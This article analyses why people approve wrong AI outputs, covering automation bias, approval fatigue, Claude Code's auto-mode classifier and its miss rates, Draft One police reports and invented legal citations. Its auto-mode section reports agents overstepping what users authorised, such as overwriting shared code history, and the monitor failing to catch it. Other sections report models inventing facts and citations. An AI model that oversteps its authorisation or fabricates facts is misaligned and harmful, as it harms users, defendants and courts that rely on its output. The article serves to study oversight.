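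Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. That time includes waiting, so it doesn't show how many minutes reviewers spent. Volume seems to have reduced reviewing more than any special trust in AI did.

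*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 224 organizations. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI and a smaller share of those with such signs, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people caused most of it. Among the group the paper calls "fleet operators", human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

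At the software company, the thinner reviews caused no visible drop in quality. Developers didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes didn't lead to an unusual number of bug fixes in the following two weeks. He and colleagues point out that these measures miss slower damage, such as code that becomes difficult to maintain. Many of the earlier reviews may have caught few problems, in which case the company lost little by dropping them. Nobody measured the share of problems that reviewers caught before or after reviews became thinner, so the data can't show whether this is true.

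### Who pays when the target goes up

The company's target counted merged pull requests, so developers got no credit for time spent reviewing their colleagues' code. The share of work that developers did outside normal hours also rose from 7% to 11%. He and his colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. They also advise deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review, so that reviewers don't have to make that decision themselves by skimming.

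Medicine has a milder version of the same problem. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) covered 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems, 1,809 of whom had adopted an AI scribe. Adopters spent 16 minutes less on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care. They saw about one extra patient every two weeks, worth an estimated $167 a month in additional billing per clinician. Their work outside scheduled hours didn't change significantly. Most adopters had chosen to use the scribe, so the comparison is weaker than a randomized trial, but it gives employers a realistic idea of how little time a scribe frees for other work.

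In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians who reported burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. Clinicians also agreed more readily that they could fit in extra patients if urgently needed. An employer could easily read too much into these survey results, because fitting in an occasional urgent patient is very different from having a permanently longer list. Karandeep Singh of UC San Diego Health, in a comment that OncoDaily reposted, put the time saved in the first two randomized trials at 7 to 22 minutes a day and warned health systems against relying on extra visits to pay for the software. He added that even those savings may be overestimates because of how the record system measures time.

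An unrealistic target would make the careful invoice clerk from earlier less accurate. At 17.4 seconds per invoice, the clerk can process about 1,655 in eight hours and leaves 17 with the wrong code. Suppose a manager who assumes checking takes no time doubles the target. The clerk then has 8.7 seconds per invoice and, after time spent on fixes, about 7 seconds for checking instead of 15. On the same curve of effort and detection as before, the clerk now catches 53% of the errors. The firm processes twice as many invoices, but 77 a day (2.3%) have the wrong code, which is worse than the 2% the clerk got wrong when coding by hand.

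## Why users approve wrong outputs

Time pressure explains only some wrong approvals. In experiments, doctors, pilots and programmers have approved outputs that contradicted their own training or an instrument in front of them. The fix depends on the cause. Users who have stopped reading may need fewer approval requests, while users who read every word and are convinced need evidence from another source.

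### Four errors in eighteen drafts

Biro and colleagues tested a confirmation step much like the one at UW Health in a simulation published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area read 18 patient messages and edited a drafted reply to each before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. According to PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians missed 66.6% of the errors on average, and only one of the 20 dealt with all four.

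*Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, describes four errors in AI-drafted messages, each missed by at least 13 of 20 physicians. Most missed even a typo in the name of a medicine, which was visible in the draft. Another draft gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Only five physicians flagged this error.

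Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without any edits. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. A reviewer relying on an edit log would have judged these physicians attentive.

The physicians' catch rate of one third is close to the careless invoice clerk's, but they don't seem to have felt careless. In a survey afterwards, 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use. Medical Economics quotes the researchers' suggestion that vigilance fell because most drafts contained no error. That may be part of the explanation, but errors were not rare, since 4 of the 18 drafts (22%) were wrong.

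The study had no group of physicians who answered the messages without drafts. Some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis even without a draft, so the results can't show how many misses the drafts caused. Older research on automation did include such a group.

### Automation bias

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simplified flights on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched a map and four gauges. When the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone, they had to press the correct button. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always right.

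The aid failed to report six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction in another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 41% of the unreported events, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. These are errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine doesn't report it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 65% of the wrong instructions. These are errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's instruction despite evidence against it.

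The students followed the aid even though they thought it was less reliable than it was. It announced 94% of events and its instructions were right 94% of the time, but on average they estimated both figures at about 82%. A notice under a draft saying that AI can make mistakes is therefore unlikely to help much, because most users already know that.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, getting 88.7 of the 100 events right, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and lost about 6 on the 12 where the aid failed. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, the aid would have done more harm than good once it failed on more than about 20% of events. A planted-error test measures only the losses, so a low catch rate doesn't prove that people would do better without the aid.

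Professional pilots have also acted on a false computer alert. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

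Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, so a second approver who sees the same screen may not add much protection.

### Trials of wrong advice from a language model

Training people to use language models doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and ordinary references as they liked. One group received error-free recommendations, while the other received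 recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnostic reasoning. The mean score was 84.9% in the group given error-free advice and 73.3% in the group given advice with errors, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The groups put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages cover all six cases, but the advice differed in only three. If the errors affected scores only in those three, they lowered them by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT's advice.

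The trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so part of the difference may reflect the lack of correct help in one group rather than harm from the errors. A simulation with 223 health professionals also measured accuracy without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that wrong recommendations in this simulation reduced accuracy to significantly below that level. The review also cites evidence that people defer more when an output is harder to check, as the formula for checking time would predict.

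A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained physicians recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The researchers calculated the rating and traffic light from the judgements of three other models. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The 95% confidence interval is 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small. The trial tested the cues together, so it can't show which one helped, but only the case-by-case cues could help a physician judge which recommendations to doubt.

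### Anchoring on a draft

Anchoring is the tendency for a first suggestion to pull later judgements towards it. It can affect even someone who thinks hard about a case, because their thinking starts from the suggestion. A physician who has just read an AI's suggestion of "stomach virus" may look for symptoms in a child that fit it, and some will.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each to a category on a standard scale of suspicion. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

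| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience only partly protected the readers from wrong suggestions. The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so a manager who saw only those cases could not have told which readers were vulnerable.

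The mammogram experiment doesn't separate anchoring from deference, because a reader who adopts the suggestion without looking gives the same answer as one who studies the image and becomes convinced the suggestion is right. The suggestion was a category number with no prose, so the results suggest that a number alone can mislead experts. Many people suspect that a language model's fluent, assured wording makes users more likely to approve wrong outputs, but the review found no study that had tested this directly.

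Dratsch and colleagues started with ten correct suggestions because they assumed that early success builds trust. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of that assumption with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a supposed AI reading of a greenhouse gas figure, and had to say whether the reading was correct. The first three readings were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how well they judged the remaining seven, four of which contained errors.

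The workers' attitudes mattered more. Those who said they were sceptical of AI and automation in a survey a week earlier missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct readings. Three examples may be too few to change someone's opinion. Staff training that briefly demonstrates a model's mistakes might fail for the same reason.

### Errors that users can't recognise, and facts that aren't there

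Workers in the same experiment caught 82% of readings with a wrong digit and about 77% of readings that gave a real number from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules for what counted as a valid figure, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. One table had a correct reading that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% judged it correctly.

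Inattention doesn't explain this pattern well. Workers spent just under a minute on each screen on average, whether the reading was right or wrong and whether or not they judged it correctly. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no meaningful effect. It was only £0.75, so a larger one might have worked, but it wouldn't have given workers knowledge they lacked.

Beck and colleagues also varied what happened when a worker marked a reading as wrong. Some had to type the correct value, while others could move on. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct readings. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, a difference that disappeared in a fuller statistical model. The typing requirement therefore made people less willing to mark readings as wrong, whether or not they were. In many confirmation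 steps, too, accepting takes one click while rejecting means doing the task by hand.

Missing facts are even harder to catch, and people in the highlighting experiment at Accenture found few of them unaided. If every sentence of general advice about stomach viruses is accurate, a physician who checks it sentence by sentence will find nothing to correct, even if the advice leaves out an important fact.

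The errors of omission in Skitka's study have a similar cause. The students had learned to wait for the aid to flag problems, so when it missed one, nothing prompted them to act. This may be why the training reduced only errors of commission. People can learn to question an instruction when it appears, but to notice a missing one they have to keep checking all the time.

### The tendency to miss rare targets

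Rarity also makes people more likely to miss things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) studied searches like those of baggage screeners in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. Observers missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's summary in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*.

The effect also occurs outside laboratories. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a study in which readers missed 30% of cancers in the clinical setting, where cancer is rare, but 12% of the same cancers in a setting where it was common. A particular kind of target can also be much rarer than targets in general. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a search game in which players spotted 92% of illegal items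 that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a clerk who watches for two suppliers that the model often mixes up may still miss a kind of error that occurs twice a year.

Fleck and Mitroff argued that many of these misses happen because people press the wrong key in haste. They repeated the experiment with 20 people, half of whom could press a key to take back their previous answer. When 2% of displays contained a target, people without this key missed 31% of targets, compared with 10% for people who had it. Many observers had evidently seen the target but had already pressed "absent", since they were answering in less than three seconds on average. When users approve many outputs in quick succession, this is a good reason to add a short delay before each action takes effect and show an undo button.

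It doesn't account for the mammograms, though. Fleck and Mitroff note that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, too long for that kind of slip. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. Its 60 participants searched for a letter T among Ls and, after one in four searches, reported whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the rare-target effect. The result surprised the researchers and needs to be repeated with a task that people do for a living.

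Most attempts to help people detect rare targets have had disappointing results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and making people respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

If the rare-target effect found with shapes also holds for sentences, users will catch a smaller share of a model's errors as the model improves. In the earlier calculation, the catch rate fell because the clerk chose to spend less time checking when there were fewer errors to find. The rare-target experiments suggest that it could fall even if the clerk means to check as carefully as before.

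### Approval fatigue

Programming agents make many requests for approval, and this repetition can wear down users' attention, a decline called *approval fatigue*. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 people, only three reported reading permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A program that uses past clicks to learn which requests it can stop making may therefore be learning from approvals that users gave without reading.

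Users often have too little information to judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents' handling of files and found that inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not enough about its effect on the files. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

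Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic infers from the high approval rate that many users click through without reviewing.

The 97% approval rate isn't enough to support that inference. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejected only dangerous requests would approve 99.9%. People may also reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently, so the 39% doesn't mean that users find danger in two plans out of five. Plans are also more worth reading because they decide much more of the work, and they tell the user more. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and marked changes are the most informative kinds of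 request, while most approval prompts in products display a raw command on a single line. The difference between the 3% and 39% rejection rates probably reflects all of these factors as well as fatigue.

### One dangerous command

To measure how often users catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. The testers used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which wouldn't run even if the tester approved it.

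Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

Approval fatigue may explain some of the decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show it. If it came later for testers who clicked through prompts faster, some of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue. Testers also approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session, so fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of these approvals. Habits from earlier work, trouble reading commands and the rarity of danger could explain the rest.

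The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had no files of their own to lose, and they may have assumed, correctly, that the environment was harmless. Someone about to delete a customer's database might check more carefully. But the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% shouldn't be taken as the catch rate of programmers in general, but the general rate would have to be much higher to be reassuring.

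### An automatic check instead of a prompt

Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a second model allows or blocks each action. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, raising the share blocked by less than one percentage point over auto mode alone.

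Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, explains how the check works. The agent can read files, and edit them within the project, without being checked. For riskier actions, the second model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. The designers withheld these because a persuasive justification could lead the model to allow a bad action. A fluent draft may influence a human reviewer in the same way.

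On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October it announced that it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps on those plans. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

The company commissioned the experiment, published the results itself, and has an interest in them. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, and that its models for long tasks become more practical when nobody has to approve each step. This interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for modest design flaws to explain, but an independent replication would be useful.

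The automatic check also missed 11% of commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous. Willison (2026) points this out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, while agreeing that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour. Less obvious cases are harder to detect. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses it examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", which doesn't clearly authorise overwriting the code's shared history. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a separate test in which automatic permission systems missed some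 overreach when the requests were deliberately ambiguous.

Anthropic calls the switch to an automatic check "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. Few users seem to review that carefully. A quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission prompts turned off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. For these users, the automatic check adds a safeguard where there was none.

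Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, but it comes from people working on their own projects.

### Skimming as a reasonable use of attention

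Much of this behaviour may be sensible, because reading every routine prompt in full leaves less attention for the rest of the work. The article on mammographers calls the rare-target effect "probably adaptive" under most circumstances, because it usually makes sense to give up early on a search that almost never finds anything.

Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous, reading a command takes 10 seconds, and a reader recognises half of the dangerous ones. By the inequality from the section on choosing tasks, reading each command is then worthwhile only if a dangerous one would take more than about 56 hours of work to put right. A programmer with a recent backup can therefore reasonably approve commands without reading them, but doing so is reckless when connected to a live customer database.

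This view explains the Claude Code figures quite well. Users pay more attention to plans than to single commands, and plans affect more of the outcome and are easier to judge. Testers with nothing to lose approve nearly everything. The view is also consistent with Skitka's findings, in which students made errors by following the aid but still got more right overall than students without it.

The idea that skimming is a reasonable choice fits the physicians less well. More than a fifth of the drafts in the Biro study were wrong, and in a clinic the child with ketoacidosis could have died. Skimming would be reasonable only if the physicians believed that errors were much rarer, or if they took less care because the patients were fictitious. People who skim on purpose should also know they are taking a risk, yet three quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe. *Exploring Dependence,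 Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners, who likewise said they still verified what models produced. They may well do so, but a survey can't show what their checks miss.

The pilots' behavior is harder to explain as a decision to save effort. They acted on a single alert but said afterwards that one wasn't enough, so they hadn't met their own standard of reasonable care. Mind wandering isn't such a decision either. The workers who read emissions tables spent nearly a minute on each table and still let through 69% of the errors that depended on the rules.

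Incentives can help show whether people skim because checking isn't worth the effort. If that is the reason, a larger reward should make them check more. A larger reward reduced overreliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, but the bonus had no effect in the emissions experiment. Holding users accountable is likely to improve checking only when they can see the evidence, know enough to judge it and have so far had little reason to look.

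## What happened in deployed software: police reports, insurance claims and court filings

Unlike researchers who plant errors, people using deployed software don't know in advance which outputs are wrong, so the evidence has to come from logs, leaked documents and court orders. Police officers, insurance doctors and lawyers have all signed outputs that a program prepared, and each group left a different kind of record.

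### Draft One: police reports from body-camera audio

Axon, which dominates the US market for police body cameras, also sells Draft One, a program that drafts police reports. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a version of GPT-4 turns the transcript into a first-person narrative. The officer chooses the recordings, enters the type of incident and the level of the charge, and picks a length of about 200 to 800 words. A draft is available five minutes after the recording stops.

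Draft One doesn't analyse the video images, so a knife on a table will be missing from the report unless somebody mentions it or the officer adds it. Axon therefore advises officers to describe aloud what they see. Customers have reported worse results with long interviews, car chases and noisy scenes, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) paper *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024).

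The officer must do at least two things before submitting the report. First, they must fill in or delete every bracketed blank, marked [INSERT], where the recording lacked a necessary fact. The program does not accept a report that still contains one. Second, they must type their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail, believe it matches their recollection and are willing to testify to its accuracy.

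Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes two more safeguards that a department can add. One, the second safeguard in Stanley's paper, inserts absurd sentences into the draft, such as a claim that an international spy network turned out to be a group of trained squirrels. The officer must remove them before submitting the report. Stanley quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that most agencies "are saying no, they wouldn't use it". Police in Warren, Michigan, did use it in a 60-day pilot. WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* describes a demonstration there in which the inserted sentence gave the main suspect an alibi involving a time loop.

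An officer can find a time loop by skimming. The planted sentences therefore test whether somebody has looked at the text, but they can't show whether that person would notice a wrong street name. (Planting realistic errors to measure the catch rate is a different use of the idea, which a later section covers.)

The other optional safeguard requires the officer to change a minimum share of the words, which the department sets between 10% and 40%. Warren set it at 10%, or 40 words in a 400-word draft. Moving words counts as changing them. An officer could meet the minimum by moving one 40-word passage, or by filling four blanks with ten words each, without reading the rest. A department can also make the minimum a recommendation, which officers can ignore.

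Officers who use another company's records system copy the narrative into it from Axon's program. They can copy up to half of the narrative, in pieces of 250 characters, before Axon's program prompts them to sign.

Departments can also restrict which incidents officers use Draft One for. It is off by default for felonies and incidents that ended in an arrest, but according to Stanley, Axon executives said in a webinar that most agencies then using it had turned it on for all incidents.

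### How well an officer can check the draft

Officers seem well placed to check these drafts because they were at the scene and the program shows the transcript and recording beside the text. But when an administrator creates a new role in Axon's evidence system, the default settings let people in that role read transcripts and use Draft One without being able to play the recordings. If the transcript has a misheard word, the draft will match it, and an officer who can't play the recording can catch the error only from memory.

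Stanley argues that the draft can change the officer's memory. People's recollections shift when they receive new information about an event, so an officer who reads the draft first may come to remember what it describes. Without that influence, the officer's account and the recording would be two separate pieces of evidence. Stanley suggests that officers instead dictate their own account, have software transcribe and tidy it, and keep the audio. This is the answer-first design described earlier, but it takes less time because officers speak instead of typing.

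### What Draft One's logs show

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation of Draft One based on Axon's manuals and public records from dozens of police agencies. EFF found that the program kept neither the original draft nor any later version, and that the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what the model wrote or what the officer changed.

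Some departments couldn't identify which reports had been drafted with AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, requires a disclosure in every such report, so it could search for the product's name, and it found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. EFF also found that on at least three occasions a bug had let officers get around the safeguards against submitting unread drafts. Axon had disclosed the bug to the police department in Frederick, Colorado.

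Axon chose not to keep the drafts. In a recorded discussion that EFF reviewed, one of its product managers said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon representative compared the drafts to the successive versions an officer writes in a word processor, which nobody has to save. Axon told Ars Technica, which covered the findings in *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, that officers remain responsible for every report and that police have always kept only the final version.

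The comparison has some force, since few people would want every abandoned sentence kept on file. But an officer who drafts a report unaided writes both the first draft and the final version, whereas a model writes Draft One's first draft. Without a saved copy of that draft, a defence lawyer who wants to know whether the officer or the model wrote "he made a threatening gesture" has only the officer's memory to rely on.

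Axon has since changed Draft One. A feature it scheduled for December 2025 lets US agencies keep the original draft. Police1 reports that California has required this since January 2026. Departments in other states have to switch the feature on. Draft One saves the first version the officer saw, but not the edited versions or what the officer typed or dictated to help produce the draft. Administrators can now also run a department-wide report on the use of Draft One.

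### Time, accuracy and known errors

The independent evidence doesn't support the claim in Axon's 2025 product card, *Draft One*, that the program saves officers "multiple hours every week". In a randomized trial in one police department, officers with Draft One finished their reports no faster than officers without it. Ian Adams, the criminologist and former police officer who led the study, told WXYZ that officers still had to spend time verifying and correcting the drafts. He also cites a 2025 study in which a different program added 18.5 minutes per incident.

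A trial in one department can't settle the question, and the software has changed since then. The result is slightly reassuring about checking, because officers who signed drafts unread should have finished sooner. If they saved no time, they probably spent some time reading and editing the drafts.

A later study, described in an undated ACLU post, tested report quality. Ninety-two senior officers, with an average of 22 years' experience in approving reports, read a set of 80 reports, including 20 from Draft One, and couldn't tell which were which. They rated the Draft One reports lower on accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. But accuracy was one of five measures, and with that many, one result at p = 0.038 could fairly easily occur by chance. The ratings also reflect how accurate the reports seemed to experienced readers, which may differ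 from how well they matched events.

In Heber City, Utah, a camera picked up dialogue from the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog*, and an AI-drafted police report stated that an officer had turned into a frog (Axios, *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog*, 2026). The officer caught the error before submitting the report, according to Sims in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer*. Sims attributes the draft to Draft One, but the department was also testing a second program, and accounts differ on which one wrote it.

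The second error would have been much easier to miss, because a past threat is an ordinary detail in a police report. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) recounts a test of Draft One on a past case, described by Australia's ABC News. The draft claimed that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. According to the officer who checked it, the woman said in the recording that there had been no threats. The error could have affected whether prosecutors brought a charge.

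An officer caught the error in both cases, but this is little evidence of how often officers catch such errors. An error that nobody catches becomes part of the report. Estimating the catch rate would require carefully comparing the original drafts and final reports with the recordings. This is impossible for reports written before agencies could keep the drafts, because those drafts are gone. The drafts that agencies now keep make an estimate possible in principle, but somebody would still have to listen to the recordings.

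After a domestic disturbance in Gilbert, Arizona, an officer submitted a narrative with the standard Draft One acknowledgement. According to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, court commissioner Daniel Fenzel found probable cause for the misdemeanours but gave the evidence limited weight because he had little information about how much the AI had contributed. He also rejected a felony charge, but that was because the narrative didn't support it. In a drunk-driving case involving another program, Truleo, Fenzel couldn't tell which of the alleged facts the officer had written. He found no probable cause and released the suspect.

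### PxDx: denying insurance claims in batches

The health insurer Cigna used a much simpler program called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It compared the code for a treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered that treatment necessary. Cigna paid automatically if the codes matched, and otherwise the program proposed a denial. Although PxDx isn't a language model, it is relevant here because a professional then had to confirm the proposed denial.

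In many states, a doctor working for the insurer must review a claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. Former Cigna employees told ProPublica and The Capitol Forum that the company's doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*). One former Cigna doctor said a batch of 50 took about 10 seconds.

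Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. An average that low could include only a few careful checks. A doctor who studied one claim for ten minutes would have to deny 499 others instantly to average 1.2 seconds.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx checks the codes on common, inexpensive procedures and helps it pay doctors faster. It also said that nobody is refused care, because the check happens after treatment. That is true, but a patient whose claim is denied may still get the bill.

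One of those patients, Nick van Terheyden, was a doctor himself. Cigna refused to pay about $350 for his vitamin D test, and he won only after taking his appeal to an independent reviewer. His case proves that the step let through at least one wrong denial, but it can't show how common they were. Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, which on 300,000 denials would mean 15,000 appeals and 285,000 claims that no one looked at again. Some of those denials would have been right, since a list of matching codes can be accurate even if nobody checks its results. The timing data show that the doctors can't have read the files, but not how often a doctor who had read them would have disagreed.

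Two Cigna members in California filed a proposed class action, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, in July 2023. Cigna said it couldn't confirm that PxDx had affected their claims. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest go ahead.

### Court filings with invented citations

A language model asked for legal authorities can invent a court decision with a plausible name, volume and page number. Many of the best-known examples involve general-purpose tools. According to the Associated Press, Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, blamed himself for invented rulings in his own lawyers' papers and said he hadn't realised that the Google tool he used for research could make things up. Programs made for lawyers should make fewer of these errors, because they can draw on a collection of real decisions.

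Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It held just over 500 cases in November 2025. The database covers people with and without lawyers, and in many cases the court never established which tool had produced the text, so the total isn't a count of failures in legal software.

*Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance dispute, is one of the cases in which the tools are known. A lawyer on Lacey's side prepared an outline for a brief using Google's Gemini and two legal research products, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision. He sent the outline to colleagues at a second firm, K&L Gates, who used it in the brief. They didn't know he had used AI to prepare it, and nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing.

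The brief went to Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to settle disputes over evidence. About 9 of its 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited decisions didn't exist. Wilner wrote that the citations had at first persuaded him, or at least interested him, and that he discovered the problem only when he looked them up. When he asked the lawyers about the two decisions he couldn't find, they removed those and filed a corrected version, which still contained at least six errors. In May 2025 he ordered the firms to pay about $31,100.

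The second filing is more revealing because the lawyers already knew that the brief contained invented cases. They seem to have fixed the errors that somebody had pointed out without looking properly for others. This is also the main risk with highlights, since users may check only the marked text.

Wilner's order doesn't establish which of the three programs invented which citation. Gemini may have been responsible for all of them, so the case is poor evidence about the quality of legal research software. It is better evidence about the confirmation step, because the lawyers had to check the citations whichever program produced them. Cases like this one can't show how often lawyers catch invented citations, because courts don't hear about those caught before filing, and Charlotin's database doesn't include those that the judge and the opposing lawyer also missed.

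Opposing lawyers don't always provide the second check they are supposed to. In an Australian murder case, the defence filed misleading documents created with AI, and the prosecutor admitted that he hadn't read the defence's references. *Judge criticises lawyers acting for boy accused of murder* reports that he didn't verify the documents further because he agreed with their conclusion. The software used is unknown, but a second reader who already agrees with a document has little reason to check it, whatever produced it.

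### What each step lacked

| | Could the user see the evidence? | What was missing | Who found the known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft One | Usually, beside the draft | A record of what the model wrote | Officers reviewing drafts |
| PxDx | Not during the batch sign-off | The patient's file and time to read it | A patient who appealed |
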